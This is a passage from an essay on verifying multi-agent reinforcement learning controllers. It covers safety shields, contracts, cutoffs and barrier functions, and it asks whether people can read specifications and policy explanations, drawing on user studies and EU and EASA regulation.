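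Proofs about whole journeys are harder still. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the most mature tools check single decisions, but a policy that passes at every step can still become unsafe as small errors build up. Methods that follow the policy over many steps have to overestimate the set of states it can reach, and the overestimate grows with the number of steps.

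Some networks can be copied exactly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a soft decision tree that computes the same function, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. Checking the tree was 21 times faster than checking the network in one small control task and twice as fast in another. However, each test in a soft tree can combine many inputs, which makes the tree harder to read.

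*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that a guarantee about the copy holds for the original network if the original's memory stays close to a fixed set of discrete states. Suppose the network always scores its chosen action at least μ higher than any other. If memory drift can reduce this lead by at most ε and rounding by at most 2ρ, the choice can't change as long as μ is larger than ε + 2ρ. For example, if μ is 0.2, ε is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01, the lead is still at least 0.13. The proof requires these limits to hold for every valid input, so an average fidelity score isn't enough.

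### What would settle the matter

An important missing experiment is a simulation of these drones flying together under the trees' control. The published comparison is between a model of the trees and the networks, so two errors could cancel out. For instance, the model might overestimate how often the trees collide, while the trees collide less often than the networks. Running the model, the trees and the networks from the same starting positions would separate these errors.

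The researchers could then repeat the comparison with clustered starts, where collisions are more likely, and report the results for each trained team separately. They could also plant a rare fault in a network, such as the dangerous response to one message, and check whether the trees reproduce it. If the trees regularly miss such faults, engineers shouldn't use them to certify a network, even when their fidelity is high.

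A positive result would support the method for networks of this kind, but only statistically. A proof would require a bound on how often the whole team departs from its trees in states from which a collision is possible. If the 0.3 per cent figure for the trees is correct, one departure in about 29,000 steps would be rare enough to meet the 1 per cent limit.

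## What happens to both requirements as agents are added

Farooq and Iqbal checked their drones in pairs because every extra drone multiplies the number of joint states. If each agent has 1,000 states, three agents have a billion joint states and five have 10¹⁵. The number of pairs grows much more slowly. The table assumes a program that checks a million states per second:

| Agents | Joint states | Time to check them all | Pairs | Time to check every pair |
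|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 1 s | 1 | 1 s |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 min | 3 | 3 s |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 10 | 10 s |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁶ years | 45 | 45 s |

A faster computer hardly helps. If the agents are identical, the program can ignore which agent is in which state, which cuts the time for five agents to about three months. A sixth agent would bring it back up to 45 years.

Checking pairs of agents only works for specifications about pairs, such as avoiding collisions. Garg and colleagues list another common requirement, that a team's radio network must stay connected. If drones 1 and 3 are out of range of each other, the network is still connected as long as drone 2 can relay their messages. Checking only drones 1 and 3 therefore can't show whether the team meets the requirement.

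### Short policies can produce surprising behaviour

Individual policies don't have to get longer as the team grows. The priority rule for the doorway, for example, is one sentence whether there are two robots or two hundred. But predicting what the team will do can still get harder.

Suppose each car in a convoy brakes 10 per cent harder than the car ahead. If the first car brakes at 2 m/s², the second brakes at 2.2 and the fifth at 2.9. The sixteenth would have to brake at 8.4 m/s², which is impossible if its brakes can only manage 8. Someone who read the rule and tested it on five cars would find nothing wrong. Checking neighbouring pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the difference within each pair is always 10 per cent.

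So a reader faces much the same difficulty as a model checker. Some methods for keeping proofs manageable also save the reader more work than others.

### One shield for the team, or one for each area

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) begins with a central shield. Before training, a program computes all the joint states from which the shield can keep the team safe forever. During operation, the shield receives every agent's position and proposed action. If the combined actions would take the team out of those states, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible to keep the team within them.

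With two agents on four grid maps, a central shield prevented all collisions. On three of the maps, the agents also earned more reward than without a shield. But the researchers couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

They therefore also tried giving each block of 3 by 3 cells its own shield. Suppose a corridor has six cells, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. A robot in cell 4 that wants to enter cell 3 requests a transfer from its current shield to the other one, and both shields must approve it. If another robot is in cell 3, the shield there rejects the request and the first robot stays in cell 4. Its current shield must allow for this by keeping other robots out of cell 4 until the first robot has left.

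With shields for separate areas, four simulated agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. In the harder of two scenarios, agents without shields collided more than 14,000 times. Handovers between areas can cause delays, though. On one of the two-agent maps, the average journey took 14.0 steps with area shields and 12.0 with a central shield.

The method also needs continuous communication between the agents and the shields. Each shield can handle only a fixed number of agents at once, so the method scales better to robots spread across a large map than to robots crowded around one door.

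### Shields that need no messages

Agents can act safely without exchanging messages if each has its own list of permitted actions and every combination of actions from those lists is safe. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis built such lists in 2022 by splitting up a central shield. They start with one safe action for each agent and add actions one at a time, but only if every resulting combination is still safe. Each agent must also still be able to tell which list applies next.

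However, separate lists exclude many safe combinations of actions. Suppose several robots are at the doorway, and each can wait or enter. A central shield can allow any one of them to enter, or none. With separate lists, only one robot can have "enter" on its list, because otherwise two might enter at once. The lists therefore permit at most two combinations, while the number of safe combinations grows from three with two robots to eleven with ten.

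*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) describes a method in which an engineer specifies which joint states the team may move into next, possibly as a sequence of steps. A program then generates a separate shield for each robot from this description. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with what its robot has observed, and permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them. Even robots that cannot see their surroundings can cross each other's paths safely this way, by counting steps to time their moves.

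They tested the shields on a grid of 4 by 4 cells with nine obstacles. The robots chose at random among their permitted actions, so the results show how much freedom the shields leave, not how well a trained team would perform. These are the results for the more permissive of two descriptions:

| Robots | How far each robot sees (cells) | Runs in which all reached their targets (%) | Runs in which the shield had no safe action to offer (%) |
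|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 25.6 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 92.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 53.3 | 2.2 |

Shielded robots never collided, whereas unshielded teams of three collided in 97 per cent of runs. But adding a third robot to a grid with only seven free cells greatly reduced what the shields could allow. Seeing one cell further recovered some of the loss. A stricter description always left the robots a safe action, but that action was often to stay still, and fewer than 1 per cent of runs with three robots succeeded.

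### Promises in a fixed order

Robots can act more freely if each can assume that the others guarantee certain behavior. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) use it in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* to compute a separate shield for each car in a platoon. Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above zero and below 200 m.

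At first sight, each car only has to look after the gap in front of it. But in the model, cars that touch come to a standstill, so a car hit from behind can no longer control that gap. No shield can prevent this, because the car can't control what is behind it. Brorholt and colleagues solve the problem by working forward from the back of the platoon:

1. Compute a shield that lets the rear car control its gap, whatever the other cars do.
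2. Remove every situation from the model in which the rear car hits the next one, because its shield now rules them out.
3. Compute the next car's shield in this smaller model, and continue in the same way up to the front.

The cars agree on these promises before they set off, so they don't have to exchange messages on the road.

Separate shields take far less time to compute than a central one. The researchers tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but gave up after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds. Because the cars are alike, the researchers could use that shield for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten, and a longer platoon would need no further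 computation.

The shielded cars kept an average gap of about 29 m. The best unshielded policy from a standard training method kept about 19 m, but the researchers found that it risked a crash. The two groups of cars also learned in different ways, so the shield may not account for the whole difference.

In a simulated chemical plant with ten linked tanks, the shielded team had lower costs, at 172 compared with 291. One tank's outside supplier can't always meet the demand of the consumer that the tank serves, so the tank can be guaranteed not to run dry only if the tanks feeding it are given the same guarantee first. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

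A fixed order also limits how many cars' proofs a failure can affect. If the fifth car from the back violates its guarantee, the proofs for the cars ahead of it may no longer hold, but the proofs for the four cars behind it don't depend on that guarantee.

### When two promises depend on each other

Sometimes no order is available because each agent needs the other's promise. Suppose two robots share a corridor and must both keep left to avoid a collision. An engineer proves two statements:

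- If robot 2 always keeps left, robot 1 always keeps left.
- If robot 1 always keeps left, robot 2 always keeps left.

One proof may show that robot 1 keeps left if robot 2 does, and another that robot 2 keeps left if robot 1 does. Both statements can be true even if both robots drive on the right all day, because neither "if" is then satisfied. Each proof relies on the other's conclusion, so together they don't establish that either robot keeps left. One remedy is to have robot 1 keep left whatever robot 2 does, which then guarantees that robot 2 keeps left too.

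The other option is to add a starting condition and let each promise depend only on the past. Both robots start on the left, and each promises to keep left at the next step if both have kept left so far. By induction, neither ever leaves the left. The promises must refer to the past because, if each robot promised only to be on the left whenever the other is, both could switch to the right at the same moment without breaking their promises.

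*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes circular promises safe by checking them all together. A set of promises, one or more for each agent, forms a contract, and the promises must together imply the specification. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep all the joint states in which nobody has broken a promise.
2. For each of these states, look for a list of actions for each agent such that every combination leads to a state that is still in the set. Delete the state if no such lists exist.
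3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
4. Accept the contract if the team's starting state is still in the set.

A team that starts in this set and keeps to its lists can never leave it. One test has two "holders", which keep doors open by standing on pressure plates, and a "runner", which goes through the doors. Until it reaches its goal, the runner must always have a way back. Without promises from the holders, the runner's list has to keep it from going through the doors, because a holder might step off its plate. If both holders promise to stay put until the runner arrives, it can go through.

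In three of the six tests, including this one, separate lists without promises could not both meet the chosen specification and let the agents do the task. Where such lists worked, contracts improved the reward and brought it closer to that of a centrally controlled team. The agents don't need to communicate during a run, as long as each can tell from its own observations which list applies.

However, the program still examines the joint states, so this method doesn't remove the growth shown in the first table. The default tests use two or three agents. The search also has many possible contracts to try. For the car platoon, it considered 12,001 and accepted 22. Brorholt and colleagues avoid examining the joint states, but they rely on people to find the right promises and a suitable order, a task they call "an art".

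### Joining separate controllers with a barrier function

Engineers can also start with controllers that ignore the rest of the team. In *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems*, Sundarsingh, Das and colleagues (2023) first compute a controller for each agent's own task, such as reaching a target. They then combine the controllers and use a barrier function to remove actions that could endanger the team. Because this may leave some agents unable to finish their tasks, they finally compute a new controller from the remaining actions.

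The method divides continuous positions into cells, which requires an extra margin. Suppose two robots in a corridor must stay 1 m apart and the cells are 20 cm long. Each robot may be up to 10 cm from the centre of its cell, so the centres must be at least 1.2 m apart. Smaller cells reduce the margin but increase the number of states.

Sundarsingh and colleagues report that the method takes much less computing time than building one controller for the whole team from the start, but it permits fewer actions and works from fewer starting positions. Its last step still involves the combined system, though with fewer actions to consider. Each agent also needs the other agents' positions, because the barrier function depends on them.

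### Proofs for any number of identical agents

Some proofs hold for teams of any size. Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* describes how to find a cutoff, a team size chosen so that if a specification holds for every team up to that size, it also holds for all larger teams. The engineer describes one agent, computes the cutoff and runs a model checker on each team size up to it.

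The convoy shows why the cutoff has to come from a proof. In a convoy of up to 15 cars, no car needs to brake harder than 8 m/s², but a sixteenth car would. Any valid cutoff for that specification must therefore be at least 16, which testing five cars could not have revealed.

No program can find the answer for every system, and some systems have no cutoff. Kouvaros reports that systems without one often involve impractical cycles that repeat a number of times determined by the exact number of agents. If all the agents act in step, a cutoff always exists and a program can compute it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used such methods to verify rules by which robot swarms gather or forage, whatever the number of robots. With other colleagues, they also computed the largest share of faulty robots that a swarm can tolerate.

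These methods check the rules the agents already follow, so they don't restrict actions, reduce reward or add messages. But the agents must all be copies of one description, or of a few descriptions for different roles. The priority rule doesn't fit this requirement easily because every robot has its own number, although the short proof by hand covers any number of robots. Kouvaros leaves teams of unlimited size whose agents use neural networks to future work, so a cutoff can't yet certify a swarm running the learned policies that engineers increasingly use.

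### Which of these methods help a reader

A contract can help people as well as automated provers. "The holder stays on its plate until the runner reaches the goal" is a step in a proof that a person can also read and question. In the platoon, every car makes the same promise, so a reader only has to understand why a car can keep it if the car behind does. Because the same argument applies to each car up to the front, neither the reader's work nor the computer's grows with the number of cars.

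She can also challenge the assumptions. In Brorholt and colleagues' model, no car brakes harder than 2 m/s². Any driver can reject this assumption when it is written in plain words, because ordinary cars brake much harder in an emergency. The shields might be recomputed with a more realistic value, but only after somebody notices the problem.

Contracts can get long as agents are added. If every agent makes a different promise to each of the others, five agents make 20 promises and ten make 90. A contract also states only what an agent will or won't do, so it explains why the runner can rely on the door staying open, but not why the runner's policy chose that door.

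The other methods help less. A central shield can show which agent's action it changed, but it is a table of joint states that nobody can read. With area shields, a person can look at one block at a time, but she can't see from a single block why traffic is backing up three blocks away. A cutoff gives the size of the team she has to consider, which is useful if it is three but much less so if it is 16.

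A learned distributed certificate can run on any number of robots, but it helps least with interpretability and safety guarantees, and may help with neither. The certificate is a neural network that serves as a barrier function, which each robot applies to itself and its neighbours. It gives a person only a number for the safety margin, without an argument she could check. Garg and colleagues also rate such certificates as giving guarantees in theory but not in practice.

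### Testing whether the two requirements scale together

The studies of shields measure computing time, collisions and reward, but not whether anyone understands the team of agents. A direct test would use the same task with 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents and plant faults that appear only above a certain team size, like the 10 per cent braking rule. One group of engineers would receive the individual policies, and another would also receive the contract used in the proof. Both groups would predict whether a given team breaks its specification and, if it does, find the fault.

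For each team size, the researchers would record how long the proof takes, how many safe actions the shield forbids, and how accurate and quick the engineers are. If the proofs still finish for 32 agents and the engineers with the contract are as accurate as they were for four, both interpretability and the safety guarantee scale to 32 agents on this task. If the proofs finish but the engineers do no better than chance, only the guarantee scales.

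The test should include a team whose agents have different roles, like the one in the chemical plant. A convoy of identical cars is the easiest case for both the computer and the reader, so success there would be little evidence of success with a mixed team of drones, vehicles and robots.

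## Who has to understand the system, and whether they can

Engineers who look for faults before a team of robots goes into service are only one of the groups that may have to understand it. The doorway robots have at least four kinds of reader, with different questions and very different amounts of time:

| Reader | Typical question | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | In which situation do both robots enter at once? | Weeks, with a simulator |
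| Certifier | Does the specification rule out everything this building can't tolerate, and do the proof's assumptions hold here? | Weeks or months, mostly with documents |
| Operator | Is robot 2 waiting for a good reason, or should somebody step in? | Seconds |
| Accident investigator | What did each robot detect, and what made it move? | Months, but only with what the robots recorded |

Priorities also differ between projects. Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one that can't accept any accident and so must predict what the system will do. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues summarise a 2024 seminar of safety engineers from industry and universities. The participants added senior managers, the media and the public to the audiences for explanations,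 and concluded that the field has no consensus on the minimum an explanation should provide for a given audience and purpose.

### What regulators require

Several of the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems correspond to a particular group that has to understand the system. Article 11 requires technical documentation for the authorities, and Article 12 requires automatic logs. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it properly, largely with the help of instructions for use. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

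None of these articles requires a readable policy or a mathematical proof. They entitle an operator to enough information to supervise the system, which a good manual and a clear display might provide even if a neural network chooses the actions.

For drones and other aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning these requirements into detailed specifications. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists AI assurance and explainability as separate themes. Assurance means evidence that the system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared limits. Explainability means the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand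 the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. EASA says the two are most useful when regulators consider them together.

EASA now also treats explanations for engineers and explanations for operators as separate problems. Its first guidance on machine learning covered both in one chapter. In the March 2024 edition, EASA moved explanations for development and post-flight analysis into the part on AI assurance, and put explanations during operation under human factors. Explanations for engineers are therefore part of the evidence that the system is safe, and explanations for operators are judged by whether operators can use them at work.

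Some future systems will have no operator to inform. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Without an operator, the designer, the certifier and the investigator would be the only people who have to understand the system.

### Reading a specification

A certifier has to judge whether the specification says what people want, because a proof of a misread specification protects no one. Researchers often assume that she can do this if the specification is in temporal logic, since each symbol has an exact meaning. Suppose an agent in a game must reach a flag within 30 steps and never come within one cell of an opponent. Somebody writes:

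F[0,30] (at the flag) ∧ G[0,20] (more than one cell from every opponent)

F means "at some point in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". An agent that passes right beside an opponent at step 22 and reaches the flag at step 25 satisfies the formula but loses. The formula looks right, and it is easy to imagine a winning run that satisfies it. To find the mistake, a reader has to look for a bad run that also satisfies it.

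In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge whether a specification guarantees that an agent will win a game. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 62 adults each judged 30 specifications for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. For each one, participants decided whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

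Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because participants also had to identify which of two faults an invalid specification had, and some may have noticed a problem but named the wrong one. But the mistakes were mostly in the dangerous direction, since participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the agent to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people stopped once they had found a single winning plan.

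Participants preferred the English translation of the formulas, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. This casts doubt on the idea that decision trees are inherently readable, and it suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. An older study that Siu and colleagues cite found a similar pattern among students learning the specification language Z, who interpreted 89 per cent of the symbols correctly but only 63 per cent of the incomplete operations.

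People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, although the correlation was weak. The 13 who knew them well were very confident, whether they were right or wrong, and equally so in both cases. A certifier whose confidence followed this pattern couldn't use her own doubts to decide which specifications to recheck.

The experiment is weaker evidence about professional certification. Most participants were new to the task, earned 67 cents per correct answer and had no software to help them. A certifier has more time and more at stake, but her specifications are also much longer than the 17 to 49 symbols in the experiment. In MIT News, Siu concluded that formal methods may be interpretable in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

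That conclusion is stronger than one experiment on a game can support, but Siu and colleagues found no experimental support for the opposite claim in the literature they reviewed. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but the authors.

### Making readers work through examples

Teachers often find that students learn more when they have to do something with the material. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL* with 55 people and a similar game. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning runs that the specification permits before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program rejected any run that broke the specification.

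| Group | Correct answers (%) | Average time (min) |
|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62 | 20 |
| Runs required, not checked | 66 | 36 |
| Runs required and checked | 67 | 40 |

There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50 per cent and the results can't be compared with the earlier 45 per cent. The exercise roughly doubled the time, but the groups' scores did not differ significantly. Only about 15 people remained in each group after exclusions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The five-percentage-point gap between the first and last groups is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 16 points.

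When nobody checked the runs, 34 per cent of them broke the specification. For invalid specifications, the runs drawn with wrong answers obeyed the specification more often than those drawn with right answers. A person could therefore understand the rules well enough to draw three permitted, winning runs and still miss a permitted run that loses. Others seem to have reached the right answer by drawing a losing run that the specification forbids.

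One participant had a better strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it. A model checker searches for a counterexample in the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do the searching and show people runs that only just satisfy the specification. In the flag example, it might show the agent beside an opponent at step 22. The reader would then only have to recognise that this run is bad, not think of it first.

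*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to writing specifications. A user who can't write temporal logic labels example runs as acceptable or not. Suppose she accepts a run in which a robot picks up a parcel and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. The formula "pick up at some point and deliver at some point" permits both runs, so the program discards it. The program then looks for a run that some of the remaining formulas permit and others don't, and asks her to label it.

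Judging a single run is probably easier than judging all of them. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who had learned temporal logic checked single runs against a formula, and those people scored higher than the participants in Siu and colleagues' own study. But the method discards every formula that conflicts with a label, so one careless label can eliminate the right specification. It also can't add a requirement that all its candidate formulas omit, such as right of way, however the user labels the runs.

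### Working beside a readable policy

An operator has to understand a machine while doing something else. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this in the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house and a computer-controlled helper collects and prepares materials. Two four-leaf decision trees control the helper. One infers what the person is doing, and the other chooses the helper's next action.

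In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. They saw either no explanation, a short phrase about what the helper was doing, or the trees with the active branches highlighted. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the helper's current decisions, but only the trees helped them predict its next ones, which an operator must do to intervene in time.

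In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the helper as fast as they could, and the benefit of the trees disappeared. Less skilled players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. Skilled players were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display showed both trees instead of one. The researchers think that reading took skilled players more time than it saved, because they could already guess what a cooperative helper would do. They divided players into skilled and less skilled only after looking at the building times, and the groups had just 17 and 13 people, so the difference between them needs confirming.

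Participants nevertheless rated the helper with visible trees as more intelligent and a better teammate. When the display showed only the tree for its actions, they also trusted it more. The helper always cooperated, so trusting it was harmless, and the experiment can't show whether people would follow a readable helper when it was wrong. It does show that higher ratings can accompany worse performance. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI, which similarly found that people often performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

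For an operator of several robots, reading time is a bigger problem. Suppose she supervises ten robots and needs 3 seconds to read one small tree. Checking all ten takes 30 seconds, and in that time a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 30 m. The display would have to select the robots that need her attention, and she would depend on that selection as much as on the explanations. In Boggess and colleagues' user studies, explanations improved people's predictions about robot teams, but the participants didn't have to supervise robots while answering questions.

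Operators could also study the policy when they have time. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) lets people view and edit their teammate's decision tree after each round of a cooking game. The same arrangement might suit a warehouse between shifts.

A tree policy can also work better with people even if no one reads it. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested a tree policy for the same kind of game with human partners. The policy earned the highest average reward in all five kitchens when it predicted what the partner would do and chose its actions accordingly. For instance, if it predicts that the partner will deliver a finished soup, it starts preparing onions for the next one. This is evidence that prediction helps a team, but it doesn't show whether people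 understood the tree.

### Explanations that are wrong

Over-reliance becomes dangerous when an explanation is convincing but false. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out that a car's action and its explanation can each be right or wrong. A correct explanation of a wrong action, such as "the car should have stopped at the red light", helps engineers find the fault. If the explanation is also wrong, the passenger gets no warning and engineers get no help finding the fault.

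Researchers showed six short driving videos to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. It explained three ordinary scenes correctly. When the researchers asked why a car was turning left in a video where it turned right, the model answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. It described a red light when asked a misleading question about a scene without traffic lights. For a video of a car driving through a red light, the model answered that the light had turned green.

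Six chosen videos can't establish an error rate, and newer models may handle such questions better. More fundamentally, the model received only the video and the question. It had no access to whatever was controlling the car, so even its correct answers were plausible descriptions of the scene, not faithful explanations of the car's actions. A passenger can't tell the difference, and neither could a robot operator reading captions that a language model wrote for a camera feed.

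Investigators need a record from the controller itself. For a car that has hit a pedestrian, Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the questions into three phases:

- Before the impact, did the car detect the pedestrian, obey the speed limit and brake?
- At the impact, did it register that it had hit a person, and stop?
- Afterwards, did it alert the emergency services and the authorities?

The public seems to expect good answers about collisions. In one survey, 97 per cent of respondents expected the software to be aware of the collision, and 94 per cent expected it to stop the car at the scene. A log of detections, commands and times could answer such questions, but not why the network failed to detect the pedestrian.

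### Does safety depend on human understanding?

The case that it does has three premises:

1. Only people can judge whether a specification expresses what they want, and a proof is no use if it doesn't.
2. After a failure, somebody has to find the cause before the system can safely run again.
3. If a person is supposed to intervene, she has to know when.

The first premise is the hardest to deny. Hurley and colleagues could have written the winning conditions of the capture-the-flag game as a formula and had a program compare it with each specification. They chose a game because its winning conditions are clear, and used it as a stand-in for aims like "watch out for nearby cyclists" that nobody can write down so easily. They also cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in carrying them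 out.

The second premise requires more for some faults than for others. If the robots braked too weakly on a wet floor, a filter's record and a braking test are enough. If a network has learned to stop at yellow floor tape, somebody has to find out what the network responds to.

The third premise applies only where a person is supposed to intervene, and it is demanding. The heavily loaded warehouse robots, closing at 2 m/s, had to start braking when they were 6 m apart. An operator who needs 2 seconds to notice the danger and press a button would have to start reacting when they are 10 m apart, while everything still looks normal. Without knowing how the robots normally behave, she would either press the button too late or stop them constantly.

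Critics reply that testing and monitoring can do much of this without anyone understanding the policy. The researchers at the German roundabout measured how their cars drove and discovered that the cars pushed in. An automatic monitor can react within a tenth of a second, which no operator can. Engineers can often reproduce a failure by replaying it. EASA follows similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need to be qualified if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

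This reply largely refutes the third premise, at least for dangers that develop within seconds, but it is much weaker against the first. A monitor compares behaviour with a specification, so somebody has to validate that specification too. Testing reveals a problem only if somebody includes the right situation and recognises the result as bad. For example, the system would have passed a roundabout test that counted only collisions.

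So safety does depend on some human understanding, mainly of the specification, the assumptions and the records of failures. The argument doesn't establish that anyone has to understand the whole policy, which helps the case for opaque policies. But that case still depends on people getting the specification right, and in the experiments on reading specifications, people were poor at checking even short ones. This is also a problem for supporters of readable policies. If many people misjudge a few lines of text, the trees of about 1,800 tests that Farooq and Iqbal extracted from their drones are unlikely to reassure a certifier, and even the extracts of 8 to 15 nodes would need testing on readers.

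### A study that could settle it

Researchers could give professional engineers and safety assessors the same simulated warehouse team and the same number of hours to make it safe. The team would contain planted faults of different kinds, such as a missing right-of-way rule, a braking value that is too optimistic, and a network that relies on floor tape. Random assignment would decide what each participant receives:

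- Group A gets testing and monitoring tools.
- Group B gets the same tools, the specification with automatically generated borderline runs, and the filter's records.
- Group C gets everything that group B has, and the policy as a short tree.

The main result would be how often the team still causes harm in situations nobody has seen before, after each participant's corrections. If group A does as well as the others, testing and monitoring are enough for this task. If B does better than A but C does no better than B, people need to understand the specification and the records but not the policy. If C does best, a readable policy itself makes the system safer.

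A separate experiment would test operators with one, four and eight robots. The researchers would make some explanations false and count how often operators follow them. A control group without explanations would show how often people make the same mistakes anyway. The researchers should also record workload, unnecessary interventions and how long people take to notice a fault.

Both experiments need more people than the earlier ones had. If scores vary as much as in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, researchers need about 36 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of ten percentage points.
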